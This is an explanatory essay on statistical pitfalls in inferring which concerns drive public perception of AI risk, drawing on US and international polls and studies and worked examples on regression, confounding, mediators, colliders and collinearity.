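# Errors in Inferring Which Concerns Drive Public Perception of AI Risk

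## What it means to say a concern drives AI risk perception

AI risk perception is how dangerous a person judges artificial intelligence to be. Researchers measure it with survey questions, some about AI as a whole and some about particular harms such as job loss, misinformation or human extinction. A concern is a worry about one of these harms. Surveys of both kinds are now common, and their readers often want to know which concerns make people see AI as dangerous.

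Claims about what drives public perception of AI risk tend to take the form "people's fear of AI is about X, not Y", but a person can worry more about X and still worry about Y. In the release for Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist Brian O'Neill concluded that Americans are "much more worried about AI being used by people to do harm" than about AI itself threatening humans. Asked which concerned them more, 52% of respondents chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. But in the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

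People act on claims about which concerns drive AI risk perception. Blue Rose Research's March 2026 slide deck, *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, argues that voters treat AI and the cost of living as "all part of the same problem" and recommends populist economic messages that raise support for Democrats. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), a reply from the technology policy think tank ITIF, dismisses the deck as "a Democratic Party messaging document". The deck's purpose doesn't make its numbers wrong. A bigger gap is that its experiments, covering over 1,000 videos, measure support for a party and don't test whether economic worry makes anyone see AI as more dangerous.

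Campaigners for AI safety get similar advice. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), based on focus groups held in July and August, recommends starting with present worries (jobs, data centers, harm to children) and only then moving to catastrophe. In the first round, participants supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risk, which counts against the assumption that people must have this worry before they support such policies.

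A concern drives AI risk perception if changing the concern changes the perception. This is a causal claim, and a high rating for the concern doesn't establish it. Suppose every respondent in a survey gave misinformation the maximum score. Misinformation would top the ranking, but it could not explain why some respondents find AI more dangerous than others do. The ranking also would not show whether respondents would find AI less dangerous if they worried less about misinformation.

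### How worried people are

The general level of concern is fairly clear. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five US surveys, from Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, Annenberg and Ipsos, and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one. The size of the gap depended a good deal on the wording. Pew offered a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", which 37% chose, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. In the Ipsos survey, almost everyone chose a side, with 57% calling AI bad for society and 42% calling it good.

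In Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, the "more concerned" share was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Nearly all of the rise came in the year after ChatGPT's release, but timing alone can't show that the release caused it.

On pace, Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported for the AP-NORC polling center that 64% of US adults think AI is developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Figures for separate harms come from ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), an account of the October poll that Ipsos ran for ABC and The Washington Post:

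| Possible harm | Share of US adults seeing a "high risk" |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
| Elimination of many jobs | 65% |
| People unable to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Extinction comes last in the ABC poll, at 33%, although only weeks earlier Quinnipiac found 73% concerned about a threat to human survival. The two results are compatible because ABC counted people who see a high risk, while Quinnipiac counted people who are at least somewhat concerned, and someone who thinks extinction is unlikely can reasonably be quite concerned about it. Quinnipiac's "very concerned" share, 38%, is much closer to the ABC figure. A table like this shows how many people see a serious risk in each harm, but not which of these worries shapes their overall view.

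### The statistics behind "drives"

Inferring drivers from levels of concern requires statistical analysis. According to *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), the dominant approach in this field is to regress a single attitude on demographic or attitudinal predictors. The examples below use invented numbers, except for one that returns to the AP-NORC poll.

**Correlation.** Five respondents rate their worry about job loss from 0 to 4 and the danger of AI from 0 to 10. Their job worries are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and their danger ratings, in the same order, are 2, 6, 4, 10 and 8. Danger ratings tend to rise with job worry, but not at every step. The raw correlation, r, measures how closely the two ratings follow a straight line. It runs from -1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line), and is 0.8 for these five people.

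**Regression.** A regression finds the line that best predicts one variable, the outcome, from one or more others, the predictors. "Best" means that the squared misses add up to as little as possible. For the same five people the line is

$$\text{danger} = 2.8 + 1.6 \times \text{job worry}$$

so each extra point of job worry goes with 1.6 more points of predicted danger. The person with a job worry of 3 gets a prediction of 7.6 and actually answered 10. Since surveys use all sorts of scales, researchers often restate the slope in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. With a single predictor the restated slope is simply r, 0.8 again.

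**Partial coefficient.** Now take 400 respondents and add worry about misinformation. Job worry correlates 0.50 with perceived danger, misinformation worry correlates 0.60 with it, and the two worries correlate 0.50 with each other. A regression with both predictors gives each a partial coefficient, or beta: the predicted change in the outcome, in standard deviations, for one standard deviation of that predictor with the other held constant. With two predictors there is a short formula:

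$$\beta_{\text{jobs}} = \frac{r_{\text{jobs}} - r_{\text{misinfo}} \times r_{\text{between}}}{1 - r_{\text{between}}^2} = \frac{0.50 - 0.60 \times 0.50}{1 - 0.25} \approx 0.27$$

The same calculation for misinformation gives 0.47. The figure for job worry falls from 0.50 to 0.27 on the same data because the two measures make different comparisons. The raw correlation compares people who differ in job worry and in everything correlated with it, while the partial coefficient compares people who are equally worried about misinformation but differ in job worry.

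A different 400 people would have produced a somewhat different coefficient. The **standard error** estimates how much the coefficient typically varies from sample to sample. It is about 0.044 for the job coefficient, and halving it would take roughly four times as many respondents.

A 95% **confidence interval** extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, which gives 0.18 to 0.35 for the job coefficient. If researchers repeated the survey many times and built an interval this way each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. The AP-NORC poll has a margin of error of 2.9 points, so the interval for its 64% figure is roughly 61% to 67%. A simple random sample of 2,140 people would have a margin of only about 2.1 points. The difference is most likely due to weighting, which makes a sample resemble the population but reduces precision. The poll's 2,140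 interviews therefore give about as much information as a simple random sample of 1,140. Ignoring weighting when computing a coefficient's standard error usually makes the interval too narrow.

Suppose worry about AI-written school essays has an estimated coefficient of 0.06 with a standard error of 0.05. If the true coefficient were zero and the model's assumptions held, estimates at least this far from zero would occur about 23% of the time, so the **p-value** is 0.23. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, so this one is not. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the effect is zero.

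Statistical power is the probability that a study reaches significance when an effect of a given size exists. If the standard error is 0.05 and the true coefficient for essay worry is 0.10, the study will reach significance about 52% of the time. Reaching 80%, the usual target, would take about twice as many respondents.

### Four studies and what each can test

Most of the worked examples come from four published studies. The studies differ in what, if anything, the researchers randomised, which determines how well each can support a causal claim.

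The simplest study is a survey by Clearer Thinking, which publishes psychology research and reasoning tools. Travis M. reports in *Study Report* that the team recruited 403 US adults in October 2025 and showed them 16 concerns in random order, from low-quality AI content to AI systems that might themselves suffer. Participants rated each from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). A random 200 saw a one-sentence definition of each concern, and the other 203 also saw a longer description with examples. The survey asked about general concern for one's own life and for society, both before and after the list. For most of the analysis, however, "overall concern" is the average of the 16 ratings. This average is sensible for comparing groups of people, but using it to test which concerns drive overall concern would be circular, since each concern makes up one sixteenth of it.

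*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) comes closest to testing whether one worry displaces another. It tests the "distraction hypothesis" that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention away from present harms such as bias. In three online experiments between February and June 2024, Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned 10,800 people to groups (3,000 Americans in the first experiment, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third). One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about existential risk. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely each outcome was and how large its impact would be, though not every study included all three ratings. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered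 69 hypotheses before collecting the data. Random assignment lets them identify what the headlines caused, but it does not randomise the worry itself, and a headline can shift several worries at once.

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, used the 2023 AIMS survey (Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience) of 1,099 US adults, conducted between May and July. Perceived risk is the average of respondents' ratings, from 1 to 7, of four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, people in the USA and future generations. The team regressed support for slowing AI development, and for banning some advanced kinds of AI, on demographics, then added trust in government, companies and AI, and finally added perceived risk. The study therefore tests whether perceived risk predicts policy support,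 rather than which concerns drive perceived risk. It involved no randomisation, and the survey's method was preregistered but the hypotheses were not.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, is the largest and most recent of the four studies. It surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. One question measured risk perception on a scale from 1 ("always an opportunity") to 7 ("always a risk"). In the main part, a conjoint experiment, each person compared nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and chose between them. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international. The experiment therefore shows how these features affected people's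 choices. Risk perception was not randomly varied, so the study estimates its link to support for regulation with an ordinary regression and group comparisons.

Roser's comparison would have excluded all four, because it left out every poll that used a panel anyone can join. As a warning about such polls, Roser cites one in which a fifth of US adults younger than 30 endorsed the claim that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew later put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, and only 3% of that age group endorsed it. Opt-in panels probably distort estimates of how many people agree with a statement more than they distort the relations between answers. But respondents who click down the same column without reading will make all the concerns look more closely related than they are.

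### Three ways to get it wrong

Someone who runs these regressions properly can still wrongly conclude that one concern drives AI risk perception and another does not. Three errors account for many of these false conclusions.

One error is misreading correlated predictors. In the invented survey of 400, the coefficient for job worry fell from 0.50 to 0.27 when the model also included worry about misinformation. The two worries overlap, and neither coefficient includes the part they share, so the drop doesn't show that fear of AI is mostly about misinformation. With ten more overlapping worries in the model, job worry might appear not to matter.

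Another error is overlooking suppression, where a predictor's coefficient grows or changes sign when another predictor enters the model. If worry about plagiarism correlates 0.20 with perceived danger and 0.50 with worry about misinformation, and worry about misinformation correlates 0.60 with perceived danger, the formula above gives plagiarism worry a partial coefficient of about -0.13. An analyst who doesn't compare that figure with the raw correlation may conclude that people who worry about plagiarism tend to see AI as less dangerous, when in the same data they tend to see it as more dangerous.

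The last error is treating "not significant" as "no effect". The estimated effect of worry about school essays had a p-value of 0.23 and a confidence interval from -0.04 to 0.16. That interval includes zero, but it also includes 0.10, an effect the study had only an even chance of detecting.

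## Deciding whether to ask about ratings, predictors or causes

Surveys about AI concerns can answer three questions, and reports often treat an answer to one as an answer to another. The ratings question is which concern people rate highest. The prediction question is which concern best predicts how dangerous a person thinks AI is overall. The causal question is which concern, if it changed, would change that overall view. The answer to each question can be a different concern, even within one survey.

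In this invented example, six people rate three concerns from 0 to 4 and the overall danger of AI from 0 to 10.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Mean | Correlation with danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | none can exist |
| Job loss | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.66 |
| Superintelligence | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.84 |
| Overall danger of AI | 3 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 5.5 | |

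Misinformation is the answer to the ratings question, but it can't predict anything because its six ratings are identical. Their standard deviation is zero, and the formula for r divides by the standard deviation of each variable. Regression software will drop the variable or return an error. Worry about superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at essentially everything) has the lowest mean but is the best predictor.

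The table doesn't settle the causal question. All six people are equally worried about misinformation, so comparing them can't show what effect that worry has. The correlation for superintelligence may come from something else, such as a general tendency to worry about new technology.

Published results mix these questions too. Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* reports that inaccurate information worries both the public and experts, while job loss worries the public more than experts. Those are ratings results, as is the ranking in the Clearer Thinking survey, where misinformation came top of the 16 concerns and AI suffering came last. But Travis M. also concludes from the survey that concern "is not primarily driven by lack of knowledge", which is a causal claim. It rests partly on the finding that people's self-rated knowledge of AI did not predict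 their concern, and partly on an experiment within the survey, in which longer descriptions raised average concern by 0.14 on the 0 to 4 scale, an increase that chance could explain. Only the experiment bears directly on causes, and it varied just a few paragraphs of reading, a small part of what people mean by knowledge.

The right question depends on how the answer will be used. A newspaper describing the public mood needs ratings. A campaign looking for people who already see AI as dangerous needs a predictor of that view, even if the predictor doesn't cause it. Someone who wants to change minds needs to know what causes people's views. *Reflection on modern methods*, a guide to regression models in medical research, also distinguishes models for prediction from models for intervention, and adds that estimating the effect of a different variable generally requires a different model.

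### Why people's own reasons are weak evidence

Asking people why they hold a view looks like a quick way to learn its causes. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 US adults whether they agreed and why, then sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into themes. Of those 342, 36% said other priorities mattered more, 23.4% said AI would not cause extinction, and 21.6% said AI was not a threat yet.

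Rethink Priorities cautions against inferring what drives people's disagreement from the reasons they give. People may not know the true reasons for their answers, and the reasons they write down may be rationalisations constructed afterwards. A view can also rest on several reasons, each sufficient, so that removing one would not change it. A campaigner could therefore be wrong to conclude that competing priorities drive the disagreement, and that more people would agree if the statement made no comparison with nuclear war. About a fifth of those who cited other priorities also said that AI was not yet a threat, so they would still have an objection if they were convinced that AI belongs beside pandemics.

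The wording of a question can also suggest the reasons people give for their answers. The statement uses pandemics and nuclear war as examples, and many people mentioned them in their comments. Without those examples, the same people might have disagreed just as often but given different reasons. Stated reasons are still a good source of hypotheses, which researchers can test by randomly assigning people to different messages.

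### Choosing what to hold constant

Without an experiment, the answer to a causal question depends on which other variables the analyst holds constant. A causal diagram makes that choice explicit. It has an arrow from each variable to every variable that it directly affects. Say the question is whether worry about job loss makes people see AI as more dangerous. A third variable can fit into the diagram in several ways:

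| Role of the third variable | Diagram | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confounder | job worry ← third variable → perceived danger | Reading a lot of AI news raises both |
| Mediator | job worry → third variable → perceived danger | Job worry breeds distrust of AI companies, which makes AI seem more dangerous |
| Collider | job worry → third variable ← perceived danger | Either one leads people to join a campaign's mailing list |

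*Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education researchers, gives the standard rule that analysts should control for confounders but not for mediators or colliders. A confounder creates an association between job worry and perceived danger even if neither affects the other, so the analyst should hold it constant. A mediator carries part of the effect the analyst wants to measure, so holding it constant removes that part.

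Selecting people on a collider, a variable that two others both affect, can make unrelated views look related. Suppose half of 1,000 people worry about jobs and half see AI as dangerous, with no relation between the two, so that each of the four combinations has 250 people. Everyone who holds at least one of these views joins a campaign's mailing list, which gives it 750 members. Of the 500 members who worry about jobs, half see AI as dangerous. The other 250 all see AI as dangerous, because otherwise they wouldn't have joined. On the list, job worry therefore goes with seeing less danger, although the two are unrelated in the population. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, gives a medical example in which two independent diseases look negatively related among hospital patients because either one is enough for admission. A survey that recruits from a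 campaign's supporters has this problem before anyone chooses which variables to control for.

The most common trap in attitude research is probably the mediator, since so many attitudes plausibly work through other attitudes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ideology affects support for regulating AI only through AI risk perception. Ideology correlates 0.30 with risk perception, each standard deviation of risk perception raises support by 0.60 standard deviations, and nothing else connects the three variables:

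$$\text{ideology} \xrightarrow{\;0.30\;} \text{risk perception} \xrightarrow{\;0.60\;} \text{support}$$

A shift of one standard deviation in ideology therefore moves support by 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18 standard deviations. This is the total effect of ideology, and here it is also the raw correlation between ideology and support. With risk perception in the model, the formula for two predictors gives

$$\beta_{\text{ideology}} = \frac{0.18 - 0.60 \times 0.30}{1 - 0.30^2} = 0$$

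The coefficient is zero because it compares people with the same risk perception, and among them ideology makes no difference. This correctly shows that ideology has no direct effect, meaning one that bypasses risk perception. An analyst who wants to know whether ideology matters overall should leave risk perception out.

The analyst can't tell from the correlations alone which diagram is right. If the first arrow ran the other way, from risk perception to ideology, the three correlations would still be 0.30, 0.60 and 0.18. Risk perception would then be a confounder, and the correct total effect of ideology would be zero. That reversal is implausible for ideology, because most people have a political outlook before they have a view on AI, but it is much more plausible for trust.

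Bullock and colleagues ran into this problem with real data. When they added perceived risk to their model of support for banning advanced AI, the coefficient for trust in AI companies changed from -0.11 to 0.05, which is not significantly different from zero. If trusting the companies makes AI seem safer, perceived risk is a mediator and -0.11 is closer to the total effect (though the model also holds trust in AI technology constant, and that may be another mediator). If seeing AI as risky makes people distrust the companies that build it, perceived risk is a confounder and 0.05 is the better estimate. Bullock and colleagues suggest that trust in companies may matter mostly through its effect on perceived risk, but acknowledge that their data could not test causal relationships. Adding perceived risk also reduced the coefficient for conservative political orientation from 0.10 to 0.04. In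 that case perceived risk is more plausibly a mediator, for the same reason as in the invented example.

When researchers disagree about the causal diagram, Okubo (2026), in *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls*, recommends drawing every plausible version, working out which controls each one permits, and reporting the estimates for each separately. One example is the extra pay that union members earn, where researchers disagree about whether occupation and industry influence who joins a union or result from joining. Across all combinations of controls, one in five estimates of this premium was negative, which made the finding look fragile. But the premium was positive and significant under each of the six diagrams that allowed an estimate. In a seventh diagram, occupation affected joining and joining then affected occupation, and no set of controls gave a valid estimate. Trust in AI companies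 and perceived risk may well affect each other in the same way, in which case no regression on a single survey can separate the two effects.

### The Table 2 fallacy

An analyst who chooses controls to estimate the effect of one variable also gets a coefficient for every other variable in the model, and may mistakenly interpret them all the same way. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) named this mistake after the usual layout of an epidemiology paper, where Table 1 describes the participants and Table 2 lists the adjusted estimates.

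Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke, with age and smoking as confounders. The coefficient for HIV estimates the total effect of infection. The coefficient for smoking does not estimate smoking's total effect, because it leaves out any effect smoking has by making infection more likely. The coefficient for age leaves out the effects that run through smoking and infection. If something unmeasured affects both smoking and stroke, the HIV estimate remains valid, but the smoking estimate is confounded. The age estimate is also biased, because the model adjusts for smoking, which is now a collider between age and the unmeasured factor.

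*The Table 2 Fallacy*, a tutorial from the makers of the causal diagram tool DAGitty, concludes that analysts can usually interpret at most one coefficient per model as a total effect, so estimating the effects of several variables usually takes several models. Westreich and Greenland accept reporting the other coefficients in a table if the text makes clear which are total effects and which are direct. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, takes the stricter view that coefficients for control variables are not worth reporting.

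The usual analysis of AI concerns regresses perceived danger on a dozen concerns and estimates a coefficient for each with the other eleven held constant. But worry about job loss may lead people to worry about inequality. If so, the job-loss coefficient leaves out any effect that job worry has on perceived danger through worry about inequality. The inequality coefficient has no such omission, so ranking the two compares different kinds of effect.

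### Ideology and trust in Lundgren and Tallberg's regression

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that ideology and trust in government do not shape support for AI regulation. Their evidence is an exploratory regression that was not in their preregistered plan. It predicts agreement that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7, from country, demographics, perceived AI risk, trust in technology firms, knowledge of AI, ideology and trust in government.

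Left-leaning respondents supported regulation 0.09 points more than centrists, and right-leaning respondents 0.04 points less. People with high trust in government supported it 0.12 points more than people with low trust. None of these differences was significant. The difference between people who see AI as a risk and people who see it as an opportunity was far larger, at 0.63 points. Ideology and trust could both affect support through perceived risk, so the model might hide their effects, as in the invented example.

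In the study's supplement, ideology correlates 0.10 with perceived risk, and perceived risk correlates 0.11 with support, so the path from ideology to support through perceived risk is roughly 0.01. The raw correlation between ideology and support is only 0.02, so controlling for perceived risk could have removed almost no association.

Controlling for perceived risk has the opposite effect on the coefficient for trust in government. Trust correlates 0.06 with support for regulation and -0.26 with perceived risk, and the two-predictor formula gives trust a coefficient of about 0.10 when perceived risk is held constant. People who trust their government tend to see less risk in AI, and people who see less risk tend to support regulation less. If perceived risk is a mediator here, the total effect of trust in government is smaller than its direct effect.

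This check is limited because correlations don't capture the curved relationship between perceived risk and support, in which respondents in the middle of the risk scale supported regulation less than those at either end. But even if right-leaning people were 10 percentage points more likely than left-leaning people to be in the high-risk group instead of the low-risk group, that would add only about 0.06 points of support. The correlations also pool seven countries, where opposite patterns could cancel out. Refitting the model without perceived risk in each country would be a better test. On the published numbers, the objection is sound in principle but changes little about the conclusion on ideology.

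Highly educated respondents supported regulation 0.66 points more than those with little education when income, occupation and knowledge of AI were held constant. High income and high knowledge also had positive coefficients, 0.62 and 0.26. Education probably raises both, so its total effect is probably larger than 0.66. Concluding from 0.66 and 0.62 that education and income matter about equally would be an example of the Table 2 fallacy, which is the mistake of reading every coefficient in a regression as the same kind of effect.

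### When the predictor is part of the outcome

Good controls don't help if the predictor and the outcome partly measure the same thing. The clearest case is the circular one in the Clearer Thinking survey, where "overall concern" is the average of the 16 ratings. A regression of that average on the ratings would give every concern a coefficient of exactly one sixteenth. Restating the coefficients in standard deviations would make them differ, but only because

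$$\beta_{\text{concern}} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the concern}}{16 \times \text{standard deviation of the average}}$$

The "strongest driver" would simply be the concern with the most spread-out ratings.

Testing the concerns one at a time doesn't avoid the problem. If all 16 ratings vary equally and the average correlation between them is $\bar{r}$, a concern's correlation with the overall average is typically

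$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + 15\,\bar{r}}{16}}$$

If the 16 concerns were unrelated, each would still correlate at 0.25 with their average, because the average includes it. Travis M. reports an average correlation of 0.48 between the concerns, which raises that figure to about 0.72. Any of the 16 could therefore look like a strong driver.

An analyst can fix this by taking the outcome from a separate question. The survey's opening questions asked about AI's effects on participants' own lives and on society, and either would work. But the answers differed. 55% of participants expressed high concern about society, compared with 35% about their own lives, and 43% were more concerned about society than about themselves. The analyst therefore has to decide which of the two the causal question is about.

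Questions can also overlap in meaning. The four-statement risk index that Bullock and colleagues used includes a statement about human extinction, and their three-statement index of support for bans includes one supporting a ban on developing AI "that is smarter than humans". The two indexes correlate at 0.64. A person can believe that extinction is likely and still oppose a ban, perhaps because it seems unenforceable, so the correlation is informative. But for many respondents the two statements probably express a single attitude.

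The format adds to the overlap. All seven statements use the same scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and agreement always means more worry or more support for a ban, so people who tend to agree with any survey statement will score high on both indexes. The team tested for this bias with a factor analysis. A single factor accounted for 37% of the variance, below the conventional 50% threshold, but the team noted that the test is not definitive. A more direct check would be to drop the extinction statement from the risk index and see how far the index's coefficient for bans falls from 0.59. If it hardly moved, that statement would not be the source of the link, although the shared format still could be.

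## Handling concerns that rise and fall together

People who worry about one AI harm usually worry about the others too. In the Clearer Thinking survey, all 120 pairs of concerns correlated positively, even concerns as different as low-quality AI content and armed drones. The average correlation was 0.48.

Few studies publish every correlation between their questions, but many publish Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently a set of questions ranks the same people. If the $k$ questions vary about equally, alpha gives their average correlation:

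$$\bar{r} = \frac{\alpha}{k - (k-1)\,\alpha}$$

In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) asked 1,330 US adults how much they worried about eight possible outcomes of AI, from fake election audio to kindergarten robots that look like kittens. The answers had an alpha of 0.87, which implies an average correlation of 0.46 between pairs of worries. *Beyond Risk Reduction*, a study of trust in AI in China, reported an alpha of 0.82 for eight statements about risk. *A double-edged impact of AI literacy*, a study of people's willingness to use AI products, reported an alpha of 0.97 for 14 statements.

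| Study | Questions | Answer scale | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travis M. | 16 | 0 to 4, concern | 0.48 |
| Palm and colleagues | 8 | 1 to 7, concern | 0.46 |
| *Beyond Risk Reduction* | 8 | 1 to 7, agreement | 0.36 |
| *A double-edged impact of AI literacy* | 14 | 1 to 7, agreement | 0.70 |

Correlations this large cause collinearity, where the predictors overlap so much that a regression can't estimate their separate coefficients precisely. How an analyst should respond depends partly on why the concerns overlap, and published studies seem to disagree about that.

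### One factor, two factors or four classes

Travis M. infers that a general factor, a single underlying tendency, explains why people who worry about one AI harm also worry about others. Part of the evidence is a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying tendencies that could have produced the correlations between ratings. One factor accounted for about 50% of the variance in the 16 ratings. This result mostly restates the correlations, though the report presents it as a separate test. With an average correlation of 0.48, the largest factor in the simplest form of the method must account for at least (1 + 15 × 0.48) / 16 of the variance, which is 51%.

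Hoes and Gilardi also ran a factor analysis and found that the questions form two groups, with existential and immediate risks loading on different factors. They conclude that the two kinds of risk are distinct constructs.

Concerns can rise and fall together and still form distinct groups. Suppose a survey covers 16 hypothetical concerns, eight about present harms and eight about future ones. Concerns in the same group correlate at 0.58, and concerns in different groups correlate at 0.39. The average correlation is 0.48 and the largest factor accounts for 51% of the variance, as in the Clearer Thinking survey. But a second factor, which separates present harms from future ones, accounts for another 12%. The underlying tendencies to worry about present and future harms correlate at about 0.67, so they are distinct but related.

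Real scales show the same pattern. *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism* surveyed university music students with a 21-question Chinese version of an AI anxiety scale. Its analysis supported four separate factors, including anxiety about job replacement, yet alpha for the whole scale was 0.95. In *Student perceptions of artificial intelligence in higher education*, a model with separate factors for AI's perceived impact and for concerns fitted significantly worse when the factors were not allowed to correlate.

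The Clearer Thinking ratings also seem to reflect more than a general factor. More conservative participants were less worried about AI-driven inequality (r = -0.22) and about bias and discrimination (r = -0.16), but conservatism had no notable correlation with the other 14 concerns. If the ratings measured only general worry, conservatism should have correlated about equally with all 16 concerns.

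*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* sorts people instead of questions. It applies latent class analysis, which looks for groups of respondents such that, inside each group, the answers to different questions are unrelated. The data are 5,255 Americans' answers to nine questions in a Pew survey of August 2024. Six questions asked about particular concerns, and three asked about excitement, trust and regulation. The analysis settled on four classes:

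| Class | Share | Typical answer on the six concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | Extremely concerned |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | Very concerned |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | Somewhat concerned |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Mixed, with about half "not at all" or "not too concerned" |

On the six concerns, the study's four classes look very much like four levels of one general worry, although the study concludes that Americans form qualitatively distinct groups rather than a single continuum from low to high concern. The main fit statistic kept improving up to seven classes, the most the team tried, as one would expect if the method were slicing a continuum. The team stopped at four partly because a fifth class would have left one group with only 1.5% of the sample.

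The better evidence for distinct groups comes from outside the six concerns. Moderate Skeptics rated AI lower relative to human drivers than any other class did, although two other classes worried more about AI. Trust therefore seems partly independent of worry. An analyst can reasonably treat the concerns as sharing one strong general factor, with smaller specific parts, and treat trust as a separate variable.

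### Overlap that comes from answering style

Some of the overlap may have little to do with AI. Some people choose the strongest option on any scale, and others avoid the ends. If this habit accounts for a share $s$ of the variance in every answer and is unrelated to what people really think, two concerns with a true correlation of $r$ will show a correlation of

$$r_{\text{observed}} = s + (1 - s)\,r$$

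With a true correlation of 0.30 and a style share of 20%, the survey would show 0.44.

The results in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* show possible signs of this. Answers should be unrelated within each class, but 26 of the 36 pairs of questions were still related. Many of these pairs came from the six concern questions, which share a five-point scale. The Extreme Alarm class also rated all six driving hazards in the survey, such as speeding and drunk driving, as more serious than any other class did. These people may worry more about everything, or they may tend to pick the most emphatic answer, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

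Answer format alone doesn't explain why average correlations differ between surveys, since both the lowest and the highest in the table above come from agree-disagree scales. A survey can reduce the problem by mixing formats and including hazards unrelated to AI. The analyst can then control for general worry, which also removes some of the effect of answering style.

### Two concerns that correlate at 0.80

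Here is what collinearity does to a regression, with invented numbers. A survey of 400 people measures worry about job loss, worry about inequality and the overall danger of AI. Job worry correlates 0.50 with perceived danger and inequality worry 0.45. The two worries correlate 0.80 with each other. The formula for two predictors gives

$$\beta_{\text{jobs}} = \frac{0.50 - 0.45 \times 0.80}{1 - 0.80^2} \approx 0.39 \qquad \beta_{\text{inequality}} = \frac{0.45 - 0.50 \times 0.80}{1 - 0.80^2} \approx 0.14$$

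Job worry and inequality worry have almost equal raw correlations with AI risk perception. Each coefficient has a standard error of 0.072. But the p-value is far below 0.001 for job worry and about 0.055 for inequality worry, so many analysts would report that job loss drives AI risk perception and inequality does not.

Among people who worry equally about jobs, worry about inequality doesn't vary much, because job worry accounts for 0.80², or 64%, of its variance. The variance inflation factor (VIF) measures the resulting loss of precision:

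$$\text{VIF} = \frac{1}{1 - R_j^2}$$

$R_j^2$ is the share of one predictor's variance that the other predictors explain. If that share is 64%, the VIF is 2.8, so the coefficient's sampling variance is 2.8 times what it would be if the two worries were unrelated. A survey of 400 people then estimates each coefficient about as precisely as a survey of 144 people would with unrelated worries.

The split between the two coefficients is also fragile. If both raw correlations were 0.475, a shift of 0.025 each, both coefficients would be 0.26 and clearly significant. Sampling error alone could easily produce such a shift, since the standard error of a correlation of 0.50 in a sample this size is about 0.04. A direct test of whether the two coefficients differ gives a p-value of about 0.07, so the difference is not significant at the 0.05 level used to call one concern a "driver" and the other not.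 If the worries had correlated above 0.90, the coefficient for inequality would have been negative, which is a case of suppression.

### Sixteen concerns that matter equally

The problem gets worse with more concerns. Take a survey like Clearer Thinking's, with 403 people and 16 concerns, and assume that every pair correlates exactly 0.48. Assume also that each concern correlates 0.50 with a separate question about the overall danger of AI. All 16 are then equally important by construction, and the coefficient of each is

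$$\beta = \frac{0.50}{1 + 15 \times 0.48} \approx 0.061$$

Each coefficient is small, but together the concerns predict perceived danger well. They account for 49% of its variance, a share written $R^2$. The VIF is 1.8, and the standard error of each coefficient is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 - R^2}{N - 17} \times \text{VIF}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.51}{386} \times 1.8} \approx 0.049$$

A true coefficient of 0.061 with this standard error reaches significance about 24% of the time, so on average about four of the 16 concerns will be significant. A careless analyst will then list four drivers and twelve non-drivers, though only chance separates the two groups. The analyst will also overstate the four effects, because a coefficient must be at least 0.096 to be significant here, which is more than 50% above the true value.

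A standard collinearity check would not flag a problem in the example, because many analysts worry only when the VIF exceeds 5 or 10. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* used a limit of 5 for its demographic predictors, all of which were below 1.80. Even if the VIF in the example fell to 1 and the coefficient stayed the same, power would rise only to about 39%. The larger problem is that the model divides its explanation of one outcome among 16 overlapping concerns.

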